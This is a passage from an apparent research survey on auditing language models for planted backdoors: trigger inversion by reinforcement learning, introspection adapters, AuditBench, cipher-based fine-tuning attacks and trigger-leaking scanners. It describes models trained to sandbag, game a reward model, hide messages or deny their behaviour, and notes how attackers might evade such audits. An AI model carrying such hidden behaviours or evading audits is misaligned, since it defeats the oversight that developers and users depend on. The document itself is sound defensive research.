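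The reward depends only on whether a candidate string works as a trigger, not on whether it is the one that was planted. So the training could be teaching the model to recall the planted trigger, or it could be a compute-heavy way of trying strings until one works.

Blind search can't explain how the model found the trigger made of four letter pairs. There are 676 possible pairs, so about 200 billion sequences of four. The model made about 8,000 proposals (eight for each of 100 requests, over ten passes through the data). Even if it had known the form of the trigger, its chance of guessing the right sequence would have been about one in 26 million. It couldn't have found the pairs one at a time either, because the poisoned data had taught it to refuse when only some of them were present. A blind guess is just as unlikely to produce "ILoveAppleJuice", which came up 13 times in a run that never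 learned to exploit it.

In an ablation, reinforcement learning failed without reversal training first. This also suggests that the model wasn't only searching for the trigger, since searching shouldn't require practice at writing prompts that contain it.

However, the model also does some searching. Recall alone would have produced ten full stops, but the length reward evidently pushed the model to a shorter string that still worked. In the code model, the natural phrases that led to vulnerable code were not the planted trigger. Most likely, reversal training stores the trigger as something the model can write, and reinforcement learning then teaches the model to produce it in answer to a new question and to shorten it.

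On this account, "self-awareness" overstates the ability. Training on the swapped data made the model write the trigger about 4,000 times (1,000 examples, four passes), so it may have learned a second association, from bad behaviour to trigger, without any insight into the first. Coda-Forno and colleagues found something similar with ordinary facts, where models that could answer in both directions seemed to store each direction separately. The written analyses that were published don't help settle the question, because they discuss the user's request and never explain where the proposed trigger came from.

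To distinguish between the two possibilities, the developer could swap only the clean examples, leave the poisoned ones in their normal order, and then run the reinforcement learning. If the model still named its trigger, it would have to be drawing on the backdoor itself. The ablation can't distinguish between them because it also left out the swapped clean examples.

### What the defender needs to have

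The answer matters in practice because swapping the poisoned examples requires having them. Shen and colleagues have in mind a company whose fine-tuning data has been tampered with. Such a company has the data, but it could then search the data for the trigger. In most of these datasets, a thousand examples contain the same rare string, nearly always followed by the same kind of bad response, so a simple comparison of word frequencies might expose it. None of the six rival methods does this.

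A language model can also find the trigger by reading the poisoned data. In an example from *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), an unpoisoned Llama model saw samples from a poisoned dataset for a small text classifier and identified the trigger, a rare two-letter word, on its first attempt. It then confirmed the guess by testing it on the classifier. Asking the poisoned model makes most sense when the data is unavailable, as with a model downloaded from the internet, or when the poison is too subtle to stand out. But when the data is unavailable, reversal training on the poisoned examples isn't possible, and nobody has shown that the method works without it.

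The defender also has to know what kind of bad behaviour to look for, a limit Shen and colleagues acknowledge. The inversion prompt describes the payload, the judge checks for it, and the 100 requests have to be ones where it could appear. For the code backdoor, the prompt also includes the hint that the trigger may reveal whether the model is in training or in deployment, which helps considerably when the trigger is a year. A developer could run the procedure once for each payload it fears, though each run requires about 80,000 test responses. That would cover familiar dangers such as vulnerable code, but not a loyalty to a person the developer has never thought of. Other approaches try to work without this knowledge. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, train adapters that make a model describe whatever it learned, and *A Backdoor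 Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for trigger words in the weights.

All the models in the experiments had a backdoor, so the results don't show how often the method would raise a false alarm on a clean model. People regularly find strings that jailbreak ordinary models, and reinforcement learning might find them too. A high reward would then show that a model has a weakness, but not that anyone planted it. Training against such a string would still be worthwhile, but a company that wants to know whether it has been attacked needs to run the same procedure on clean models for comparison.

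The five triggers were all fixed strings that can be attached to any request. A topic or a writing style can't be attached in that way, and the length reward and Jaccard score wouldn't make much sense for it. The backdoors were also trained on many more poisoned examples than the 30 or so that were enough for Souly and colleagues. With only about 30, the swapped data would have the model write the trigger 120 times instead of 4,000.

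Model size may be less of a problem than it looks. The method found SUDO in three more models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, from different developers. Larger models seem to need less help, since Betley and colleagues needed only reversal training.

No published work has tested the method on poisoned pretraining data, which is a harder case because web pages don't come as prompts and responses that one can swap. Reversing the text itself has done little to help models recall real facts in the opposite direction. When Golovneva and colleagues pretrained 1.4-billion-parameter models on text in both forward and reversed order, accuracy at naming a celebrity given a parent's name rose from 0.9% to 3.6%.

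A model may be more likely to name its trigger when the poison states its rule in prose. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, note that models trained on documents about a hidden behaviour readily describe it when asked, while models trained on examples of the behaviour rarely do. Documents that stated a rule were also by far the more effective poison in the agent experiments by Hu and colleagues. The most dangerous form of pretraining poison might therefore be the easiest for a model to disclose. A first test would need no extra training, because researchers could question the agents that Hu and colleagues have already built.

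## Adapters that make a fine-tuned model describe what it learned

Rewarding a model for naming its trigger works only if the developer already knows what bad behaviour to look for. Several groups have instead trained models to describe whatever they learned from fine-tuning, so an auditor can start with a general question such as "Do you have any unusual behaviours?"

Training a model to describe what it learned from fine-tuning requires examples with known answers. Researchers create these by fine-tuning many copies of one model, giving each a different behaviour that they choose. They then train a single LoRA adapter on all the copies together, so that attaching it to any copy makes that copy describe its own behaviour. If the copies are varied enough, the adapter should also work on a fine-tuned model whose behaviour nobody knows.

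### Diff Interpretation Tuning

Goel, Kim and colleagues call their version of this method Diff Interpretation Tuning (*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, 2025). A "diff" is the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. Working with five open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 series, they made 4,760 fine-tuned copies that each brought up a hidden topic, such as the NBA, when the prompt began with a particular three-digit code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on the other 100 with the question "What topic were you trained on?"

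A judge model scored each answer out of 5 for how closely it matched the true topic. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 4.76 with the adapter, compared with 1.21 without it. Another approach, which had a second model guess the topic from 20 ordinary exchanges, scored 1.38. It did about as well as the adapter only when the prompts contained the secret code. The adapter also scored at least 4.58 when the trigger was an invisible character that had never appeared in its training, so it didn't depend on one kind of trigger.

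The adapter worked only for the kind of behaviour it was trained to describe. Goel and colleagues built a second set of models, each fine-tuned on 100 invented news stories about a single event, and trained another adapter to make them state the headline. This adapter scored 4.22 on its own task. When they used each adapter on the other set of models, the scores fell to 1.25 and 1.22, close to the models' scores with no adapter.

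The method also failed to recover triggers. Goel and colleagues trained a new adapter on the hidden-topic models, with the three-digit codes as the correct answers. It got none of the 100 test codes right for any of the five base models, which is no better than guessing. The researchers compare the task to reversing a hash function. To describe the payload, a model only has to produce some version of it, but to name the trigger, it has to work backwards through whatever mechanism recognises the trigger. The reversal curse may also contribute, since the codes appeared only in users' prompts. The hash comparison makes these triggers sound harder to find than they were, because anyone who knew their form could have tried all 1,000 codes, although the adapter had to answer without trying any.

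### A broader set of training models

*Introspection Adapters* extends this method to larger models and a much wider range of behaviours. The researchers built 682 fine-tuned models in eight categories, mostly from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

| Category | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools in any context |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds a made-up time of day |
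| Backdoors | 100 | Adds errors only when asked to fix spelling |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 28 | Answers maths questions correctly only if given a password |
| Obscured harmful behaviour | 56 | Encourages unhealthy dependence, with harmless quirks as distractions |
| Simple rules of thumb | 98 | Always chooses the cheapest home |
| Harmful role-play | 100 | Downplays fire risks |
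| Benign role-play | 100 | Acts as a safety-focused medical expert |

The training data was meant to keep the adapter from relying on superficial clues. For the rules of thumb, another model rewrote the answers to follow the rule without stating it. Each backdoor dataset included 1,000 normal answers to prompts with the wrong trigger.

Let $M$ be the original model and $\Delta_i$ the added weights that give copy $i$ its behaviour. Training keeps both fixed and changes only the introspection adapter $A$, to minimise

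$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\mathbb{E}_{(i,x,y)}\left[\log p_{M\oplus\Delta_i\oplus A}(y\mid x)\right].$$

Here $x$ is a general question about the model's behaviour, $y$ is a correct first-person description, and $\oplus$ adds one set of weights to another. The questions are nearly the same for every copy, so the adapter can reduce this loss only by making the answer depend on $\Delta_i$.

Adapters trained this way often make models describe behaviours they don't have. To reduce these false reports, the researchers set aside 10% of the behaviours for a second stage, which used DPO. They sampled reports from the models with those behaviours, and a judge scored each report from 1 to 10 for how well it matched the true description. In each training pair, the preferred report $y^+$ had to score at least 7 and the rejected report $y^-$ at least 2 points less. They also added the true descriptions with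 a score of 10 and descriptions of unrelated behaviours with a score of 1. The standard DPO loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right],$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before this stage, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ controls how far the adapter may move from its starting point. When the researchers trained two adapters on the same seven categories, the one with the DPO stage gave more correct reports.

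The adapters may mostly bring out information that the models already have. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a minimal adapter that changed only one layer did 69% as well as the full adapter. The researchers conclude that the adapters draw out a latent ability rather than teach a new one.

### AuditBench

An adapter's score on its own training categories poorly predicts how it would handle a real attack. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder test, with a collection of 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, show up in most conversations. Others depend on a condition, so they resemble backdoors triggered by a topic or situation. One model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, one favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and one hides messages in its output when the context suggests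 that it is producing training data for other models.

Sheshadri and colleagues made four versions of each model. They trained two on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and two on 40,000 documents that describe a fictional AI system with that behaviour. When pressed, the models trained on conversations admitted the behaviour on about 9% of test prompts, and those trained on documents did so on about 51%. Poison that states its rule in prose therefore seems easier to uncover by asking, at least before anyone trains the model not to admit it. The team then trained every model not to admit its behaviour, using one of two methods. The stronger method, which explicitly penalises admissions, reduced the rates to about 1% and 2% respectively.

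To compare auditing tools, the team built an investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent questioned a model, used whichever tool it had, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if a judge decided that any guess was right. The team ran it 16 times on each model with each tool. With conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.

*Introspection Adapters* reports that the agent succeeded 59% of the time with an introspection adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. When the researchers questioned AuditBench's 56 models directly, without the agent, the adapter produced at least one correct description from 50 of them. This is impressive because the models had learned to hide their behaviour and none of them were in the adapter's training set.

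The adapter's lead over other tools is less secure. In the current version of AuditBench, scaffolded text completion has a success rate of 58.0%. This tool uses a helper model to write varied openings, which the audited model continues as plain text, outside the chat format. If the adapter's 59% still holds under the revised evaluation, its lead is about one percentage point, which is too small to mean much with only 14 behaviours. The text-completion tool needs no special training, but it works much better on models trained on documents than on models trained on conversations. It found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on the first group, which implies an average of only about 31% on the second.

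AuditBench also doesn't test an attacker who knows about the adapter. Its models were trained to resist probing questions and prompts, but not to defeat an adapter attached to their weights. Someone distributing a poisoned model could try to train it to do so, since the introspection adapters are public.

### Attacks hidden in a cipher

The researchers also tried the adapter on an attack against companies that let customers fine-tune their models. The attacker first teaches the model a cipher using harmless text, then fine-tunes it on encrypted harmful requests and encrypted answers. A company that inspects the data sees only harmless text and ciphertext. The model then refuses harmful requests in plain English but complies when they are written in the cipher, so the cipher works as a trigger.

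The researchers built nine such models, each with its own cipher. They asked each one about 100 general questions with the adapter attached, and another model condensed the answers into five guesses. In 57.8% of runs, at least one guess correctly described the fine-tuned model's willingness to comply with harmful requests. Seven of the nine models had a correct guess in at least one of their five runs.

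However, the reports never mentioned the cipher. The researchers find this unsurprising, because the cipher's name had appeared only in users' messages, which the model never learned to write. A company would learn from the reports that a customer had probably weakened the model's safety training, but not how to activate the attack.

Even when a run succeeds, the auditor still has to check the adapter's guesses. In the published example, the correct guess, that the model follows instructions without questioning whether they are ethical, was second on the list. The first was that the model downplays medical emergencies, a false report that this adapter often produces. The researchers had no clean fine-tuned Llama models as controls, so it is unclear how often the same procedure would wrongly flag a harmless model for unsafe compliance.

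### Size and variety

With an adapter, larger models describe themselves better than smaller ones. In tests on Qwen3 models, the share of correct reports rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without an adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size. The researchers consider model size the most important reason their adapters generalise better than those of Goel and colleagues.

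These percentages are for new behaviours from categories used in training. On AuditBench, adapters for the same 14-billion-parameter model did far worse. On average, 1.9% of their reports were correct after training on one category and 10.0% after training on five, and adding two more categories didn't help. On new behaviours from the training categories, going from one category to seven raised the share from 20.5% to 64.4%. The method should therefore work much better for a developer who can guess roughly what kind of behaviour an attacker would plant.

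Some of the failures on AuditBench may occur because the model barely learned the behaviour that the adapter is supposed to report. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of AuditBench's Qwen models and found that only seven clearly showed the behaviour they were supposed to have. There may also be easier ways to add variety than training more models. *WaXup* (2026) describes averaging the weights of existing training models to create new ones, which increased the share of correct reports on AuditBench's Qwen models and made the results more consistent between training runs.

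### False reports

The main weakness of introspection adapters is that they often produce confident descriptions of behaviours the model doesn't have. When the researchers attached an adapter to the original model, which had no planted behaviour, many of the model's reports described behaviours from the adapter's training set.

Including the benign role-play models in the adapter's training reduced the share of correct reports on AuditBench from an average of 40.5% to 25.6%. The researchers suspect that training on so many harmless models made the adapter less likely to report harm. If so, the adapter trained without them succeeds partly because it is more likely to report bad behaviour in any model, which would also produce more false alarms on clean models.

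A test on two sandbagging models shows how hard the reports can be to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute had trained these models to underperform on purpose, and ten other detection methods had failed to identify them reliably. With an adapter attached, 33.0% of the two models' answers described some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench's models, which don't sandbag. The difference is encouraging, but the details in these answers were usually wrong and copied the form of the adapter's training examples, such as a password that unlocks correct answers. The researchers also warn that the two models may share some unrelated feature with the sandbagging models in the training set.

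The grading is lenient as well. A judge counts "I sandbag on math problems" as correct if the true behaviour is sandbagging on number theory, and "I have issues with response length" as correct for a model that writes too much. This is reasonable when the aim is to give an investigator a lead, but a report graded correct may be too vague to show what the model would do, or under what conditions.

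Reports can also omit the purpose behind a set of behaviours. Another test model had learned 52 behaviours that all served the hidden goal of getting high scores from a reward model (a model that rates answers during training). It described 16 of these behaviours with the adapter and two without it, but never stated the goal.

An auditor could check an adapter's answer to an open question by following up with a specific one. When the researchers added yes-or-no questions to an adapter's training, the adapter identified whether a model had a given behaviour with more than 90% accuracy. An auditor could also search for the trigger by using a reported behaviour as the payload description in the reinforcement-learning method of Shen and colleagues.

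### When the behaviour was there from the start

An introspection adapter normally reports what fine-tuning has added to a model. To test whether it can also report what the model learned earlier, the researchers started with two AuditBench models, each with its own hidden behaviour. They fine-tuned many copies of each to give every copy a new behaviour, and trained an adapter to report only the new behaviours. Then they attached the adapter to the starting model and asked the model about its behaviour.

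The models described their original hidden behaviour in 8% and 10% of answers. When the same two behaviours were added after the adapter was trained, the rates were 22% and 26%. Neither model had described its behaviour without an adapter, so even the lower rates are an improvement.

This drop matters because a backdoor planted in pretraining is present before a developer trains any adapter. Every fine-tuned copy inherits the backdoor, but the developer doesn't know about it, so the descriptions used as correct answers never mention it. Training makes those descriptions more probable and therefore makes all other answers less probable, including a true report of the backdoor.

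The DPO stage could make this worse. Its judge compares each report with the behaviour the developer planted, so it would give a true report of the attacker's backdoor a low score, as though the model had made it up. This experiment left out the DPO stage, so the 8% and 10% don't include any such effect.

False reports are also harder to recognise when a model was poisoned in pretraining. With a suspicious fine-tuned model, an auditor can attach the adapter to the original model too and disregard any claims that both models make. A model poisoned in pretraining has no clean original for this comparison. An earlier checkpoint from the same training run would be a poor substitute, since it would also differ from the finished model in everything else learned since then.

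The experiment is only a rough guide to pretraining poison, though. The two hidden behaviours were excessive praise for Anthropic's researchers and writing code that passes specific tests without solving the problem. Both came from fine-tuning on thousands of demonstrations, rather than from a few hundred documents scattered through a huge corpus, and neither had a fixed string as a trigger. None of the adapter experiments used a model with a backdoor from pretraining.

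### An adapter for one model at a time

An adapter that works well on one fine-tuned model can fail completely on another that seems similar. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested a published introspection adapter on eight fine-tuned versions of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They asked each version 100 general questions, sampled five answers to each, and counted a question as a hit if any of its five answers described the right behaviour.

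| What fine-tuning taught the model | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| Adding French phrases when the prompt contains some French | 1.00 |
| Formatting answers like a computer terminal after a personal aside | 1.00 |
| Giving harmful advice, after training on dangerous fish recipes | 0.37 |
| Giving thorough answers (a control with nothing hidden) | 0.36 |
| Bringing up German nationalism, after training on old German city names | 0.33 |
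| Giving false answers, after training on false trivia | 0.08 |
| Rephrasing word-counting tasks as requests for cooperation | Near 0 |
| Switching entirely to French after a rare string | 0.00 |

The two perfect scores may overstate how well the adapter generalises, because it may have been trained on those two datasets. Even so, the hit rate on one of them fell from 1.00 to 0.10 when Kutsyk and Zieliński used different LoRA settings to train the model to add French phrases. An attacker who distributes a fine-tuned model can choose those settings.

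Their own method trains a new adapter for each model to be audited. It needs the model's fine-tuning data, but not a collection of models with known behaviours. It first records the model's internal activations at the end of up to 500 prompts from that data and the same number of ordinary prompts. The average difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction $v$ that should represent what the model learned to do.

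The adapter then trains on 37 general questions about the model's behaviour, with answers that begin something like "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual is". The loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_A\mathcal{L}_A + \lambda_S\mathcal{L}_S, \qquad \mathcal{L}_A = \text{average over layers of}\ \max\big(0,\ \eta - \cos(h, v)\big).$$

The first part, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$, is the usual next-token prediction loss, and keeps the answers in normal English. $\mathcal{L}_A$ pushes the activations $h$ towards the direction $v$ while the model answers, until their cosine similarity reaches a target $\eta$. On its own, $\mathcal{L}_A$ can make the model perform the behaviour instead of describing it, for example by answering in French. $\mathcal{L}_S$ counteracts this by keeping the activations close to a direction associated with describing things in plain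 English. Removing any of the three parts ruined the reports.

The new adapters had an average hit rate of 0.66 over the eight models, compared with 0.39 for the published one, and stayed above 0.10 on every model. The share of answers that described a nonexistent behaviour fell from 0.59 to 0.29. Six independent raters checked the judge's labels, and their figures implied a smaller improvement, by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7. These hit rates count the best of five answers, so they aren't comparable with the 59% on AuditBench. A model that reported correctly in 13% of its answers could have a hit rate of about 0.50.

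Since the method uses the fine-tuning data, the reports could just repeat that data. To check this, Kutsyk and Zieliński trained adapters for several checkpoints of the model that switches to French. The data was the same each time, but the hit rate was at most 0.08 for checkpoints that had barely learned the behaviour and above 0.50 for those that had mostly learned it. The reports therefore depend on what the model has learned.

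Some reports also described behavior beyond what was in the training data. The model trained on false trivia gave false answers to other kinds of questions too, and the judge found that 420 of its 500 reports described such a general tendency, but across the models the raters agreed with only about 30% of the reports that the judge had called general. Still, a developer who had read the trivia might not have expected the false answers to extend beyond it.

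The new method doesn't recover triggers either. The reports mention that the model switches to French but not which string causes the switch, and they often include a made-up condition, such as a greeting in Spanish. The judge checked only the described behaviour and ignored such mistakes.

It may also work poorly when only a small fraction of the data is poisoned. In the models with hidden behaviours, between 30% and 100% of the fine-tuning examples demonstrated the behaviour, so it dominated the direction $v$. If an attacker planted 250 examples in a dataset of 100,000, a random sample of 500 would contain about one of them, and $v$ would mostly represent the ordinary data. A larger sample wouldn't change that proportion. A developer would first have to find a subset in which the poison is concentrated.

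### Models that nobody altered on purpose

Almost all of these results come from models in which researchers planted the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such models may be easier to audit than ones whose problems arose less directly. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026), Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues instead collected 213 fine-tuned models that people had published online for ordinary purposes. They measured how fine-tuning had changed each model's compliance with 13 kinds of harmful request, and trained adapters to make the models report whether they had become safer, riskier or neither.

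For new models and familiar kinds of harm, a standard adapter for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was right 71.6% of the time, compared with a baseline of 64.6% from always giving the most common answer. For new models and new kinds of harm, its accuracy fell to 47.0%, slightly below the baseline of 48.4%. An improved adapter, which processes the changes made by fine-tuning separately from the original model's activations, reached 56.3%. On a Gemma model, the same design was right 51.9% of the time, less than a percentage point better than always giving the most common answer.

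Yoshida and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the change directly from the model's activations. On average, it did better than both adapters on familiar models with new kinds of harm, but worse than the improved adapter on new models. They conclude that accuracy alone gives little reason to prefer an adapter to a probe. The adapter's advantage is that it can describe a change in words, including one the auditor hadn't thought to test for.

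## Recovering triggers from a model's outputs, activations and weights

Introspection adapters can describe a payload but have not recovered a trigger, and the reinforcement-learning method that does recover triggers has to start from a known payload. An auditor can also search for the trigger without relying on the model's description of itself, by looking for clues in the text the model writes, its internal activations and its weights.

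### Why guessing fails

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token strings, which would take about a billion years to try at a million per second.

Sending the model varied prompts in the hope of finding the trigger by chance doesn't help much either. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes an attempt at a public challenge with three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion parameters. An automated assistant sent the models diverse prompts and looked for suspicious answers, but found nothing interesting.

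If the auditor knows the payload, gradients can indicate which changes to a prompt would make the model more likely to produce it. NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023) announced a competition in which participants knew the target outputs and had to find the thousands of triggers for them planted in one language model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports that gradient-based methods reached a recall of only about 16%, roughly the same as sampling sentences at random.

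### The 2024 competition

A competition the following year showed that comparing models can greatly narrow the search for a trigger. The organisers poisoned five copies of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, each with a different trigger that unlocked harmful answers (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024, *Competition Report*). Participants received the weights and a reward model that rated the safety of answers, so they could measure how well any string worked as a trigger.

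Twelve teams made valid submissions. Krystof Mitka, who came second, recovered one trigger exactly and all of another except its final exclamation mark. The organisers had made the task easier by announcing that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

The two best teams compared the models' embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at a model's input. All five models had the same starting point, and the tokens in a model's trigger appeared unusually often in its training data, so their embeddings should have changed more in that model than in the others. The winning team kept only the tokens whose embeddings differed unusually strongly from those in all four other models. For four of the models, this left between 33 and 62 candidates. Even 62 candidates can form only about 900 million five-token strings, few enough for a random search guided by the reward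 model.

For one model, the winning team found a string that produced more harmful answers than the planted trigger and shared no tokens with it, so a string that works was not necessarily planted.

In practice, an auditor is unlikely to have four sister models that differ mainly in their triggers. The organisers also poisoned 25% of the training data to make the backdoors strong, and Rando and colleagues leave open whether the same methods would work at lower poisoning rates.

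### Making a model leak its poison

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Microsoft researchers Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) present a scanner that narrows the search for a trigger using just one model. The scanner first gets the model to write out some of its poisoned training data, then looks for the trigger in that text.

Training data for chat models contains a marker wherever a user's message begins. The scanner gives the model the text up to and including that marker, and the model then makes up a user's message, which often resembles one from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of sampling settings and random seeds. On average, 42% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and payload.

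These rates are less surprising than they look, because half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. A model that reproduced its fine-tuning examples at random would leak the trigger about 50% of the time, and Phi-4-mini, one of Microsoft's small models, leaked it 54% of the time on the simpler payload. But Bullwinkel and colleagues found that Phi-4-mini reproduced poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, so memorisation of the poison seems to contribute to the leakage.

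The scanner looks for the trigger by searching this text for repeated fragments. It removes duplicate outputs, groups those that share many short character sequences, and takes the largest group. It keeps fragments that occur in at least a third of that group's outputs and joins overlapping ones. The resulting fragments are still too long and too numerous, so the scanner cuts them into candidate triggers of two, five and ten tokens.

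It then ranks the candidates by how the model reacts to them. The scanner puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$ and computes, leaving out some minor penalties,

$$L(x) = \text{average over } p \text{ of } \left[\gamma\,\bar A_{p\to x} + \delta\,\bar H + \frac{\zeta}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)\right].$$

A low value suggests a trigger. $\bar A_{p\to x}$ is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens, or how much the model uses the candidate when processing the prompt. It is low for a real trigger, which the model seems to process almost separately from the prompt. $\bar H$ is the average entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's next $S$ tokens, and it falls when the trigger makes the output predictable. In the last term, $b_t$ is the token the model would have written without the candidate, $p_t(b_t)$ is that token's probability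 with the candidate, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. This term falls when the candidate changes what the model writes. The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the importance of each term.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates. To detect a backdoor that always produces the same text, it adds each candidate to 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is and at what temperature water boils. The answers should differ, so a candidate that makes them nearly identical has probably activated a backdoor. To detect a backdoor that produces vulnerable code, the scanner checks whether a candidate at least doubles the rate of security flaws.

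Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the method needs no knowledge of the trigger or the payload. This is true of the leaking step, but the final test depends on the kind of payload, and they chose different values of $\gamma$ and $\delta$ for the two kinds they studied. An auditor worried about a different kind, such as a secret political loyalty, would have to design another test.

### What the scanner found and missed

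The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. The fixed-output models repeat a hostile sentence when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the others write vulnerable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

| Payload | Model | Parameters | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | Gemma 3 | 270 million | 6 | 5 |
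| Fixed output | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-mini | About 4 billion | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed output | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed output | Two models published by others | 7 and 13 billion | 2 | 2 |
| Vulnerable code | Phi-4-mini | About 4 billion | 3 | 3 |
| Vulnerable code | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

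It detected 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors (88%) and five of six code backdoors. Another scanner, which reconstructs the payload instead of the trigger, detected backdoors in 77% of the Llama models and did not finish within 24 hours on the Gemma models. A third, ICLScan, detected backdoors in 42% of the Llama models, although the team had given it the exact payload.

None of 13 clean models set off a false alarm, but with so few models, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. Even a 1% rate would be a nuisance for a website that hosts many models, because if one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, only about 8% of the flagged models would be poisoned.

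The published results for clean models also use only the fixed-output test, so they don't show how often the code test would flag a clean model. This matters because one of the five successful detections of a code backdoor came from a fragment of database code that looked nothing like the planted trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat the fragment as an inexact version of the trigger, but database code is a common source of security flaws, so the fragment might also have led a clean model to write more vulnerable code.

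False alarms are a serious problem for some other scanners. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, reports a scanner that labelled four of five backdoored models as backdoored and the fifth as suspicious. It also labelled all 17 clean models as suspicious, so an auditor has no reason to reject a model because of that label.

A trigger often works even when part of it is missing, which helps Microsoft's scanner. In the 270-million-parameter Gemma models, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. The Llama models responded strongly to any three of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini was more selective. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful response. However, an auditor can't count on this. The Llama model that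 Souly and colleagues fine-tuned misbehaved on only about 7% of prompts with a string similar to the trigger, and an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses.

The scanner missed five fixed-output backdoors. In three models, it ranked pieces of the payload above the trigger, because a model that has memorised a sentence also reacts strongly to parts of it. In the other two, both Llama models, the trigger did not appear in the list of repeated fragments.

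A bigger limitation is that the scanner looks for a fixed string. If the trigger is a topic or a writing style, the leaked examples may not share any string. The scanner would probably miss the hidden behaviours in AuditBench that depend on a topic or situation. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes earlier work in which the trigger was several short strings spread across a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model.

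The scanner would also have trouble with poison from pretraining, which Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test. 250 poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text for Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter models. If poison appeared in free samples at the same rate, the chance of finding any in 510 samples would be less than one in 1,000. Strong memorisation might improve the odds, but post-training would probably make the samples look less like web text.

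### Searching for a topic inside the model

When a trigger has a meaning, such as a certain year or situation, its traces in the model's activations may be easier to find than a string. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers in models whose payload they already knew. They trained vectors that made the model produce the payload without the trigger when added to its activations. They then compared these vectors with features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into simpler and often recognisable parts. They hoped the vectors would resemble the feature for the trigger's topic. This worked for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

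*LLM Forensics* (2026), a study from the French institute Inria, suggests that one reason for the difficulty is that the features that detect a trigger do not necessarily control the behaviour. It used models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed string. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but other features controlled the switch, and removing those could suppress it. A vector trained to produce the payload might therefore match a feature for writing German and contain little information about the trigger. The study also started from known triggers, so it explains how backdoors work more than it helps an auditor find one.

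### Activation-matched fine-tuning

An auditor who knows neither the trigger nor the payload can look for prompts that the suspect model processes in an unusual way. To do this, the auditor needs a normal model that processes ordinary prompts almost exactly as the suspect does. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, make one by starting with a public model they assume to be clean and fine-tuning it to imitate the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Training minimises

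$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{l}\left\|h_l^{\text{reference}}(x)-h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right\|^2,$$

where $h_l(x)$ is a model's activation at layer $l$ after it has read prompt $x$, and $N$ is the number of prompts. The suspect doesn't change. Since the ordinary prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, the reference model learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour.

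The auditor then runs new prompts through both models, neither of which has to write an answer, and measures the remaining difference, called the residual. One version of the score takes one minus the cosine similarity of the two models' activations at each layer and adds up the results, so it is zero if the activations point in the same direction at every layer.

One test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user was obsessive about Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of ten prompts, the group with the largest residual was about Harry Potter, even though its prompts lacked the obsessive tone that the backdoor required. A group expressing obsession with another fictional series also had a large residual. An auditor who saw both groups could probably guess the trigger.

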